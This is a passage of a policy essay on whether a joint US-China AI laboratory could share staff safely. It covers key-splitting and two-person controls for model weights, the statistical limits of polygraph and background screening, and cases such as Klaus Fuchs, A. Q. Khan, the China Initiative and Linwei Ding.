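People who took part in the exchanges remember them warmly. PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation* credits them with scientific advances, a safer world and a great deal of mutual trust, and reports that both countries' laboratories wanted to continue. The exchanges are encouraging evidence that weapons scientists can cooperate on safety while keeping their designs secret, but they are weaker evidence for shared staffing. Both countries had had thermonuclear weapons for decades, so neither depended on the other's designs. Visitors who stay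 for three weeks are also much easier to keep in one building than colleagues who stay for five years.

### Dividing control of a model

The ability to unlock the weights is the easiest thing to divide in an AI laboratory. The laboratory would encrypt the weights and split the key among its owners. If the owners were the United States and China, it could add a large random number to the key, discard any digits beyond a fixed length, and give the random number to the United States and the sum to China. Either number alone looks random, but subtracting the random number from the sum recovers the key.

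Forethought would require six of the nine founding members, or two-thirds, to agree before the weights could be unlocked. Cryptographers can enforce this by choosing a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and giving each member its value at a different nonzero point. Any six members could combine their values to work out the polynomial and therefore the key, but five would learn nothing about the key because their values are consistent with every possible key.

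A split key protects weights in storage, but the laboratory has to decrypt them to run or train the model, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to copy them. Some chips keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, but the owners must trust the chip's designer, and Chinese officials might not trust an American one. Forethought would also spread the data centres across the founding countries, with half in the United States, and give every founding member's leaders access to kill switches. These measures would help if the host government tried to take over the project, but they wouldn't stop an engineer from secretly copying the weights.

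Splitting the key also fits badly with Goldstein and Salib's plan. If China is to run its own version of the model on its own chips, it will probably want the whole model. The owners could split the key to a new model while they tested it, then release complete copies to each other, as long as they trusted each other to agree on the release date.

American nuclear forces don't let anyone work alone with a weapon, and an AI laboratory could similarly require one American and one Chinese employee to approve any transfer of the model weights or change to the training code. Many software companies already ask a second engineer to check each change, so the practice would be familiar, though engineers would have to find a partner of the right nationality every time. Mixed pairs should work best against tampering, because each government would want its own citizen to reject a change that served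 the other. They would work less well against copying, because if both governments wanted an unauthorised copy for a secret programme at home, each might tell its employee to allow it. One member of a pair could also recruit or deceive the other, and a harmful change may look harmless to an honest reviewer.

The laboratory would then log what everyone did with the model, including Americans. Each owner would keep its own copy of the log so that the host couldn't alter it unnoticed. Logs mostly help investigators after the event, but they also let a laboratory look for unusual behavior without first checking where each person's parents live.

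The owners could even develop these controls together. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on encryption methods and secure hardware for model weights, while each country keeps its actual defences confidential. They warn that a rival might hide a weakness in a jointly built verification system, so they suggest publishing such systems and paying outsiders who find flaws.

### Whether researchers can work behind walls

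Dividing research between teams can make problems harder to diagnose. If a model starts to deceive its testers, the cause might lie in the training data, the reward method or an interaction between the two, and a researcher who can see only one of them may never find it. Restricting access between teams can also delay warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects the technical teams who work directly with a model to notice any danger first. Although her plan is for a purely American government project, it still requires compulsory reports to the leadership, an emergency channel and a way for staff to dissent anonymously. In a joint laboratory, these reports would also have to pass between staff from different countries.

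Secrecy and openness each carried risks in the Manhattan Project. Richard Feynman recalled that, because of secrecy, staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know how the material behaved and planned to handle it in ways that could have caused a nuclear accident. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed, and Feynman went to explain the danger. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer let the scientists discuss the whole problem at a regular colloquium, which helped them build the bomb. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

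Supporters of divided work can reply that the research itself needn't be divided. The owners could let everyone discuss the joint laboratory's training methods, keep the host's weapons data in another building and require two people for changes to the weights. The engineer would know as much about the model as her American colleagues did, and like them she couldn't alter it alone. This is the most workable version of the idea, and adopting it means accepting much of what Goldstein and Salib say about leaks. Both governments would have to accept that the methods will reach each other's national programmes. If Washington would not accept that, it shouldn't found the laboratory, because no security measures would keep the methods from a partner whose citizens had helped to invent them.

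The owners will still want to keep the methods from third countries. A country that stole centrifuge drawings would still need special materials and precise machining to enrich uranium. But any of several hundred researchers could explain a training method over dinner to someone from a Russian laboratory, without touching the weights or leaving a trace in the logs.

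## Whether vetting can find a spy

A laboratory can't control what its researchers say outside work, so it has to hire people who won't give its methods away. Individual screening is supposed to find those people. How well it works depends on the investigators' skill and on how many of the people they examine are spies.

### The polygraph study

The best-known calculation is in the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examined whether polygraphs could find spies at the Energy Department's laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed the test was more accurate than the research supported. Examiners could choose how readily to fail someone.

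| Result | Suspicious setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

On the suspicious setting, only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. On the lenient setting, the test classifies over 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct 99.9 percent of the time. An employee who passes the lenient test has about a one in 1,245 chance of being a spy, compared with one in 1,000 before taking it.

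Doctors also use imperfect tests to look for rare diseases, but they usually have a better test for patients who screen positive. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and advised that a failed polygraph should at most start an investigation.

Real screening is probably less accurate than the example. All 57 studies that the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. An employee knows whether she took a file home yesterday, but may be unsure whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Testing job applicants is even harder, because the examiner has to predict what they will do later. Some evidence also suggested that truthful people respond like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think them guilty. A Chinese engineer applying to an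 American laboratory might face both stigma and suspicion, so a polygraph could be more likely to wrongly flag her than an American applicant.

The council thought polygraphs could still deter some spies and get others to confess. But it found no evidence that they produced more confessions than an inert machine the examinee believes is a polygraph.

The Energy Department later cut its polygraph testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), a review of later research on the most common kind of polygraph test, concluded that the quality of the studies had improved little and that the council's findings still stood.

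*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* describes an experiment in which an examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones. The examiner had already excluded five others, two of them innocent, after spotting tricks such as deep breathing. At the same error rate, a test of the council's 10,000 employees would wrongly flag nearly 1,200. The experiment's test also looked for knowledge of a particular crime, so it could not screen applicants who might have done nothing yet.

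Polygraph results can be hard to interpret when everyone passes, even if investigators know that a leak occurred. In the summer of 2026, investigators polygraphed several dozen people, including senior commanders, after leaks about American weapons stockpiles. Two officials said nobody failed the questions about leaking, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). The leaker may not have been tested, or may have passed.

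The Pentagon's vetting agency has considered using AI to judge whether people are trustworthy. But it says its current project to modernise the polygraph involves no generative AI and no analysis of faces or voices, as Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*. It did not comment on other software that researchers had been developing to find deceptive patterns in language.

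### An invented case with 500 applicants

The same arithmetic applies to background investigations, though nobody has good figures for how accurate they are. As an invented example, suppose that a laboratory receives 500 applications from citizens of a rival state and that 2 percent of the applicants, or ten people, are agents. Suppose also that investigators catch 80 percent of the agents and wrongly flag 10 percent of everyone else.

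The investigators would flag 57 people on average, eight of them agents. They would clear 443, including two agents. If each agent has an independent 20 percent chance of being cleared, the chance that at least one is cleared is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The chances may not be independent, because an intelligence service that trained all ten agents to answer the same questions might get all of them in or none.

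False alarms do less damage here than in the polygraph example, where they threatened the careers of 1,598 existing employees. If the laboratory has 50 vacancies, it will turn down 450 applicants anyway, so it loses little by refusing everyone flagged, though 49 innocent people lose their chance at a job. A ban would keep out all ten agents but would also refuse 490 innocent people. If the laboratory instead picked its 50 recruits at random from the applicants it had cleared, it would have about a one in five chance of hiring at least one agent.

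Now suppose that the home state picks the 500 candidates and half are agents. The investigators are exactly as good as before.

| | Anyone can apply | Home state picks the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Agents among the 500 | 10 | 250 |
| People flagged | 57 | 225 |
| Agents among those flagged | 8 | 200 |
| People cleared | 443 | 275 |
| Agents among those cleared | 2 | 50 |
| Agents expected among 50 recruits | 0.2 | 9 |

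The investigators look much better in the second case, where 89 percent of the people they flag are agents, compared with 14 percent in the first. But nearly one in five of the people they clear is also an agent.

An agent has a 0.2 chance of passing and an honest applicant has a 0.9 chance, so passing multiplies the odds that someone is an agent by 0.2/0.9, or two-ninths. When anyone can apply, the odds fall from one agent per 49 honest applicants to one per about 220. When the home state picks the candidates, the odds fall from one agent per honest candidate to one per 4.5. To make the home state's candidates as safe as the screened open applicants, investigators would have to catch 99.6 percent of agents. A laboratory that took open applications and screened nobody would have 2 percent agents, a smaller share than a laboratory that carefully screened the home state's candidates.

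Who nominates the candidates can therefore matter more than how good the screening is. But nobody knows what share of nominated or independent applicants are agents. A government that wanted the laboratory to succeed would have good reason to nominate real scientists, and it could also try to recruit or threaten people who had applied on their own. Still, a state that nominates candidates can replace a rejected agent with another and learn from the rejection.

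Screening could make a laboratory less safe if managers trusted it too much. The National Research Council warned that officials who overrate the polygraph may relax other precautions for people who pass. In the invented case, those people would include the two agents who got through.

### What Britain knew about Klaus Fuchs

Despite plenty of warning, screening failed to catch Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. He had been a Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. The German consul in Bristol reported this to the local police a year later, but British officials had little reason to trust Nazi accusations against a refugee.

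In 1941 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, looked into Fuchs before he joined secret atomic research in Birmingham. The local chief constable had nothing against him. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, vouched for him, and Fuchs said his interest in politics was only passive. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) says MI5 still had concerns, but he got his clearance. Britain cleared many scientists with communist beliefs during the war because it needed their help to win.

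Fuchs offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. If the date is right, he was not yet a spy when Britain first cleared him, and even a perfect investigation would have found only that he was a communist. Britain could have refused him for that, but it would then have had to refuse many loyal scientists with the same politics.

The Americans did not investigate Fuchs themselves. The FBI's file on the case records that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on a British assurance that security officers had cleared every member of the British team. The FBI had agreed in 1943 not to investigate people on the project unless military intelligence asked. It received Fuchs's name in March 1944 and heard of his transfer to Los Alamos that August, but nobody asked it to investigate him. When he visited again in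 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission, the project's civilian successor, approved him about two weeks after a British request.

In September 1949 the FBI told British intelligence what it knew about Fuchs. His name was in the notebook of Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician whom a court had acquitted after a spy investigation. It was also on a list of communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document. His sister lived in the United States, and her husband had been a Communist Party member. None of this proved espionage, but it would have justified further investigation.

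The security officer at Harwell, the atomic research centre where Fuchs worked after the war, reported doubts about Fuchs in late 1946, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. It found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts, as Kassimeris and Price explain. MI5 also opened Peierls's letters and found nothing. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for their communist connections but kept Fuchs, who went on spying.

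Investigators finally identified Klaus Fuchs from Soviet messages that American codebreakers had deciphered, according to the British government historians' *What's the Context?* (2020). In 1949 MI5 tapped the telephone of Peierls, the other main suspect, as well. Even with evidence from inside Soviet intelligence, one of the two main suspects was innocent.

### Records from a closed society

The German consul had been right about Fuchs's politics, although he worked for a government that lied about its opponents. A laboratory checking Chinese applicants would have a similar difficulty, because the Chinese government often knows more about its citizens than anyone else but may have reasons to hide or invent information. It could leave an engineer's military service out of her file, list a civilian employer instead and tell her referees what to say. It could also smear an honest emigrant to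 make a foreign laboratory reject them.

Investigators can check some claims outside the person's home country. For example, a ten-year series of papers with co-authors in Zurich and Toronto would be very hard to fake. But these checks mainly catch people who are only pretending to be scientists. An intelligence service can recruit a real physicist, whose degrees and papers will all be genuine.

Suppose false records reduce the share of agents caught in the invented case from 80 percent to 20 percent, while investigators still wrongly flag 10 percent of honest people. With open applications, agents would make up 1.8 percent of those cleared, barely below their 2 percent share of applicants. If the home state picked the candidates, 200 of the 425 people cleared would be agents. A clean file might even be evidence against someone if agents' files were tidier than those of honest people, who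 forget dates and lose certificates.

An interview is a poor substitute for reliable records. *Lie Detection*, a review of the research, reports that people can barely detect lies from body language. They do better when they systematically analyse what someone says, but still fall well short of the certainty a criminal court requires. According to the review, interviewing shows some promise when investigators already have independent evidence. They often won't have such evidence about someone's life in Beijing.

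### Why nobody stopped A. Q. Khan

In the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, the authorities noticed suspicious conduct early but did not use what they knew. According to Expatica, Khan worked from May 1972 to December 1975 for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and subcontractor to the uranium enrichment company URENCO. Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he started because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his projects, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology.

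India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year URENCO's Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges. He had unsupervised access to the designs for 16 days.

Khan's questions were a better warning than anything a questionnaire was likely to reveal. Either the intelligence service did not tell the enrichment plant about them, or the plant let him see the designs anyway. *Part 1* (2021), a history of the affair, adds that officials assumed anyone with a security clearance could have access to such technology, though the clearance system was not meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A clearance officer might ask whether he would spy for the Soviet Union and miss the risk that he would help Pakistan build a bomb.

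Frits Veerman, who worked with Khan, reported him to the Dutch security service. The service already knew about Khan's activities, according to the Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016). The party is not a neutral source, since it accuses ministers of deliberately letting Khan spy. But Ruud Lubbers, who was economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, confirmed part of the story in a 2005 radio interview. He said he had heard in 1975 that Khan was stealing enrichment secrets, and that the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request*.

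The Carnegie Endowment also says that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, but it dates this to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Lubbers spoke some 30 years after the events, so his dates may be wrong. In both accounts, intelligence officers preferred watching a suspect to stopping him. Intelligence officers might make the same choice at a joint AI laboratory if they hoped to identify a spy's contacts, even though the laboratory would want the spy out at once.

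Khan still had his contacts after he was removed from his job. *Part 1* recounts that he went to Pakistan in 1975 and kept asking URENCO staff and contractors for centrifuge information, sometimes through other people. The public didn't learn how serious the theft was until 2005, when the Dutch broadcaster VPRO reported that he had taken far more advanced technology than people had believed, and that the government had kept this from parliament since 1979, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005).

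### Cleared Americans who spied

Khan and Fuchs were both born abroad, but many of the people who have betrayed American secrets were Americans whom the government had investigated and cleared. John Walker, a navy communications specialist, sold codes to the Soviet Union for about 20 years before his former wife reported him. The FBI arrested him in 1985, one of a record 11 Americans arrested for espionage that year. His case led the Defense Department to set up a research centre on personnel security, as Herbig (2017) explains in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, which the centre published.

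Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying for Moscow. His spending was a clearer sign than the test results, since he had bought a house for $540,000 in cash. Investigators eventually matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, but only after they had begun looking for someone who had betrayed the CIA's Soviet sources. A routine financial review could have found the money sooner.

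Herbig collected 209 cases of Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947, an average of about three a year. Millions of Americans hold clearances, so even if ten spies escaped for every one caught, spies would probably be much rarer among them than the ten in 10,000 in the polygraph example. This rate is a poor guide to how common spies are among Chinese applicants to a frontier laboratory, because the study covers only Americans and Chinese intelligence would have much stronger reasons to place someone there.

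The American cases give a better idea of motives. *Treason 101*, security guidance that draws on a database of such offenders, ranks money first among motives, though almost half received nothing and only ten received $100,000 or more. Disgruntlement and revenge were much more common among spies who volunteered than among those who were recruited. Ideology became a much less common motive after the 1940s.

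Few of these Americans were coerced into spying, which is some evidence that blackmail is not the usual way to recruit a spy. But their cases are a poor guide to how a government recruits people whose parents live under its rule.

An earlier study by Herbig found that 65 percent of American spies were native-born, even though divided loyalties had become a more common motive, according to Secrecy News. A rule against foreign-born staff would have missed most of them. But the foreign-born may still have spied at a higher rate, since most Americans with clearances are presumably native-born. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many people of each background had access to secrets.

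These counts also depend on who gets caught. Investigators who watch Chinese-born engineers more closely will find more of their offences and also more innocent behaviour that looks suspicious. A careful spy may never appear in the data. Governments sometimes quietly dismiss a suspect instead of prosecuting, because a trial would reveal secrets. The known cases are therefore more useful for showing how spies have escaped notice than for estimating how many there are in any national group.

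### Watching people after they start

Fuchs apparently became a spy after Britain first cleared him, and Khan offered his help to Pakistan more than two years after he started work. Checks before hiring could not have detected either decision. The US government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years, but it is replacing those reviews with continuous vetting, which automatically searches criminal, financial and other records for changes as they happen. An employer can add its own records of who enters a building, opens a file or copies data.

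American records will contain almost nothing about an engineer who has just arrived from Beijing. But every year she spends at the laboratory adds bank statements, travel records and computer logs that the Chinese government did not write. A laboratory could therefore give her limited access at first and expand it as it learns more about her. This would not stop a patient agent, but having to behave impeccably for five years would delay any theft by that long.

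Monitoring also produces false alarms. If a system watched the 443 people cleared in the invented case and wrongly flagged each of them on one working day in a thousand, it would raise about 110 false alarms in a year of 250 working days. These alarms are easier to resolve than a failed polygraph, which has no follow-up test, because each concerns a particular event that investigators can check. If the system reports that an engineer copied a large file at three in the morning, a colleague can find out which file it was and whether her job required it.

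Computer logs would show someone copying model weights, but not someone describing a training method on a visit home. MI5's surveillance of Fuchs in 1947 had a similar weakness, because he was lying low and held no secret meetings that it could observe.

Colleagues may notice things that software misses, as Veerman did, but somebody has to act on what they report. Jack Teixeira, a native-born American air national guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. Members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and taking notes, and some of his supervisors knew. An Air Force inquiry found that several of those supervisors had failed to report everything they knew to security officials.

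A joint laboratory would need Chinese staff to report suspicious conduct by other Chinese staff, since they would be the most likely to notice an unusual contact or an implausible story about a former employer. They may keep quiet if they expect the security office to ruin an innocent colleague's career or investigate them too.

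## What the China Initiative found

From November 2018 to February 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese theft of American technology. Several of its best-known cases against academics collapsed, which gave scientists of Chinese origin in America reason to fear that a security inquiry could ruin an innocent colleague. Although the department was prosecuting people rather than vetting them, its investigators looked for much the same things as a vetting officer would, such as posts at Chinese universities and undisclosed foreign income. Some of their conclusions were tested in court.

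### From stolen secrets to grant forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the programme by announcing charges over the theft of trade secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an American maker of memory chips (Sessions, 2018, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*). The defendants were three people from Taiwan, a Taiwanese company and a Chinese state-owned one. The Taiwanese company pleaded guilty and was fined $60 million, but a judge acquitted the Chinese company in 2024.

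Sessions mentioned universities and research laboratories only briefly, as new targets of Chinese espionage. One of the department's ten goals was a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", its name for researchers and other insiders whom China had co-opted into transferring technology. Officials feared that each collector might pass on only small pieces of information, which Beijing could then combine, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021), an interview with two journalists who had studied the cases.

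If each piece looks harmless, investigators have no obvious theft to start from. According to the American Institute of Physics, Judy Chu, a Democratic congresswoman from California, complained that the Initiative started with a suspect, while most investigations start with a crime and then find a suspect. A personal quarrel could be enough to prompt an investigation. The FBI began investigating Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, after a visiting scholar who had fallen out with him over credit for a paper accused him of spying.

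The FBI's director said in early 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese efforts to steal information and technology and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. By October 2021 the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had contacted institutions about 226 scientists. Most of these inquiries never became public, so the prosecutions are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the people the government suspected.

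Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants, rather than with stealing anything. Such charges are easier to prove. To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors must show that there was a secret and that the defendant took it, and for economic espionage they must also show that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. They don't have to show any of this to convict someone of lying on a grant form. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the Los Angeles Times (*Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling*, 2021) that agents and prosecutors were also under political pressure to produce indictments of people with a "nexus to China".

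### Two counts of the cases

The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case and published no official total, according to APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. The department's press office instead kept a web page of examples. MIT Technology Review published its own database in December 2021. Its reporters started with the press releases on the department's page, looked up the court records, and added cases that officials had elsewhere described as part of the Initiative.

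| | Department's web page | MIT Technology Review's database |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 71 prosecutions in June 2021, fewer by late November | 77 cases with more than 150 defendants |
| Theft of secrets | No total | 19 cases with charges under the Economic Espionage Act |
| Undisclosed ties and similar academic cases | No total | 23 cases |
| Chinese heritage | Not recorded | 130 of 148 individuals |
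| Outcomes | Many convictions, few failures | About a quarter of defendants convicted |

The two counts differ partly because the department kept changing its page. After the reporters sent their questions, it removed 17 cases with 39 defendants and added two cases with five defendants. The department described this as routine updating. One deleted case concerned a man who had financed turtle smuggling from New York to Hong Kong, and a former senior official could not explain to a reporter why it had been listed. But the department also deleted the case of Anming Hu, an engineer whom a judge had just acquitted, which made the programme look more successful than it was.

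The version that the Department of Justice (2021) updated on 19 November 2021 has just under 60 entries, not all of which are separate prosecutions. A married couple who stole medical research have an entry each, and Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, appears twice. Other entries describe a civil settlement and the removal of malicious software from hacked computers. One of the reporters recalled that the case of Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was also missing, but this version includes it.

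Both sides quoted percentages that sound contradictory but can both be true, because they describe different groups of cases. The department wrote that about 80 percent of all American economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. In the database, only about a quarter of the Initiative's cases involved the Economic Espionage Act.

The Initiative's conviction rate among finished cases must have been a good deal higher than the overall figure of a quarter. Many of the defendants were hackers and others outside the United States, whom American courts will probably never try, and other cases were still pending. The China Project's interviewer contrasted the overall figure with a rate of about 90 percent for federal white-collar crime, which makes the Initiative look less successful than it was. The failures were concentrated among academics, the defendants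 most like the people a joint laboratory would hire.

### Professors and an intelligence officer

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding from the Energy Department his contracts, appointments and awards in China, and officials questioned his loyalty at a press conference, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Civil Society China Initiative One Pager* (2024). Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reported that more than 170 MIT professors signed a letter supporting him. The government dropped the case after 371 days, admitting it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

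Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to stand trial under the Initiative. The FBI visited him in 2018, and prosecutors charged him in 2020 with fraud and false statements. The jury deadlocked in June 2021. The government wanted a second trial, but in September the judge acquitted Hu because prosecutors had not shown that he misled NASA, which had funded his research. The trial revealed that an FBI agent had made false statements in the case. Justice Department officials told one of the database's reporters that the agent was "one bad apple" and that the Initiative was not at fault.

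The prosecution of Franklin Tao lasted longest. Prosecutors said he had concealed a full-time job at Fuzhou University while doing federally funded research in Kansas. A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022, after the Initiative had ended. Robitzski notes in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* that the judge reversed three of the convictions that September. An appeals court overturned the last one in 2024 because the government had not shown that Tao's false statement could have affected a funding decision.

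The case against Charles Lieber was much stronger. He had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology worth up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory, and he brought some of the money home in his luggage as $100 bills. A jury convicted him in December 2021 of false statements and tax offences. His sentence was two days in custody, which he had already served, and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he openly took a post in Shenzhen with Tsinghua University. Disclosure forms could not have prevented him from taking what he had learned at Harvard with him.

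Prosecutors did not charge any of these four professors with stealing or passing on secrets. By contrast, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain designs for composite fan blades from GE Aviation in Ohio. He cultivated a Chinese-born engineer at the company who had accepted an invitation to lecture in Nanjing, and did not apply for a job at GE himself. The engineer then cooperated with the FBI, which lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, and a jury convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets and commit economic espionage.

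Xu's arrest came seven months before the Initiative began, so the Justice Department evidently didn't need a special programme to catch him. The case also complicates the idea that a Chinese-born employee is a weak point. Chinese intelligence probably chose the engineer because of where he came from, but the FBI caught Xu because the engineer helped.

Other cases are hard to classify. In 2020 prosecutors charged several visiting Chinese researchers with hiding links to the Chinese army on their visa applications. One had admitted that his supervisor at a military university told him to study the layout of a San Francisco laboratory so that they could copy it at home. The department dropped these charges in July 2021. German thought that even the FBI's analysts had found the effort to tie the defendants to the army overwrought. A security officer might reasonably have refused the San Francisco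 visitor because he had concealed a military rank and come with instructions. But the layout of a university laboratory is seldom secret, and many honest visitors also copy what they liked when they return home.

### Why the department closed the programme

Matthew Olsen (2022), in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, announced the end of the Initiative in February 2022. Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, said genuine security concerns had driven its prosecutors and did not concede that they had been biased. But he said that by grouping cases under China's name, the department had helped create a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. He said this perception could make Chinese communities, which Beijing also targets, less willing to help investigators. He also thought that the grant cases were discouraging scientists,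 and that threats from Russia, Iran and North Korea called for a broader programme.

Olsen also changed the rules for academic cases. His division would supervise them and consider whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether it was connected to national or economic security. Researchers who corrected their own past omissions could generally expect to avoid prosecution. A joint laboratory could usefully copy this last rule, because an engineer who has left something off her questionnaire is easier to blackmail if admitting it would end her career.

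Michael Ellis gives the fullest defence of the programme in *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative* (2022), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He counts 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade secret theft and 12 cases of fraud against universities or funding bodies. He credits the Initiative, along with pressure from Congress and the Education Department, with getting universities to report more than $6.5 billion in previously undisclosed foreign funding. Some of the money came from Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but the total is good evidence that institutions had been ignoring disclosure rules.

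Ellis offers two explanations for the failed prosecutions. Intelligence agencies often won't let prosecutors use their best evidence in open court, and before January 2021, federal agencies did not have to record much of the information needed to prove that a researcher had hidden Chinese sponsorship. The first explanation may be true of some cases, though nobody outside government can check. It doesn't explain much about the Hu and Tao cases, because the courts found too little evidence that their omissions had deceived anyone or mattered, and secret intelligence about Beijing would not have changed that. The second explanation is more persuasive, but it partly supports the defendants, who could hardly be sure what the forms required. In its current questionnaire, the Energy Department asks foreign researchers directly about money from the Chinese government, so a lie would be easier to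 prove.

The Initiative provided better evidence of pressure on families than the senators' hearing in 2025. In a case over Operation Fox Hunt, Beijing's campaign to force certain Chinese nationals abroad to return, prosecutors alleged that Chinese agents brought a man's elderly father to the United States to warn him that his family would suffer if he stayed. Ellis adds the case of Cynthia and Victor Liu, American citizens whom China prevented from leaving for more than three years because it wanted their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud. Neither case involved obtaining research, but both show that Beijing will use relatives as leverage, and the Lius' American citizenship did not protect them.

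Some people who considered the threat serious still wanted changes. Andrew Lelling, the prosecutor who had charged Chen, wrote in November 2021 that the Initiative was "sound policy" but had drifted, and that the department should close parts of it, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. But he told the database's reporters that guilty pleas to tax fraud or false statements were successes, even when investigators had first looked for something worse. *The Biden Administration Should Review and Rebuild the Trump Administration’s China Initiative* (Kania and McReynolds, 2021) had already argued for rebuilding the programme from the ground up.

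The department did roughly what Lelling recommended. A year after the closure, Dechert's *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's “Death”* found that prosecutors were still pursuing cases of economic espionage and trade secret theft for China, but had dropped the name and some of the more technical disclosure cases.

### The attempt to revive it

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that would have revived the programme, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The committee's report called the closure "deeply irresponsible" and directed the department to set up an office to combat Chinese espionage and influence in American businesses, research institutions and universities. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman, defended this as necessary to counter technology theft.

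Members of Congress, more than 80 civil rights and advocacy organisations and over 1,000 academics objected to language in a spending bill that would have revived the China Initiative. Congress removed the language before passing the bill in January 2026, as the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) and Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails* reported. The vote did little to limit the Justice Department, which can bring such cases without a dedicated office. Later that year, the department's most prominent AI case ran into trouble in court.

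### Linwei Ding and the theft of AI secrets

On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Linwei Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage but upheld his seven for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. But the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. By late 2023, more than a year after the thefts began, the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

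Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In 2025 he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360, *USA v. Ding*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

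Whether a thief works for Beijing or for himself matters a great deal to a court and less to the laboratory, which has lost the same files either way. But it should affect how the laboratory screens people. Questions about loyalty to the Communist Party would probably not have identified a man who wanted to get rich from a start-up. Google hired Ding in May 2019, and he began stealing three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him. Vetting him before he joined would have come too early, as it did with Fuchs and Khan.

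Closer monitoring might have caught Ding sooner. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, and a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

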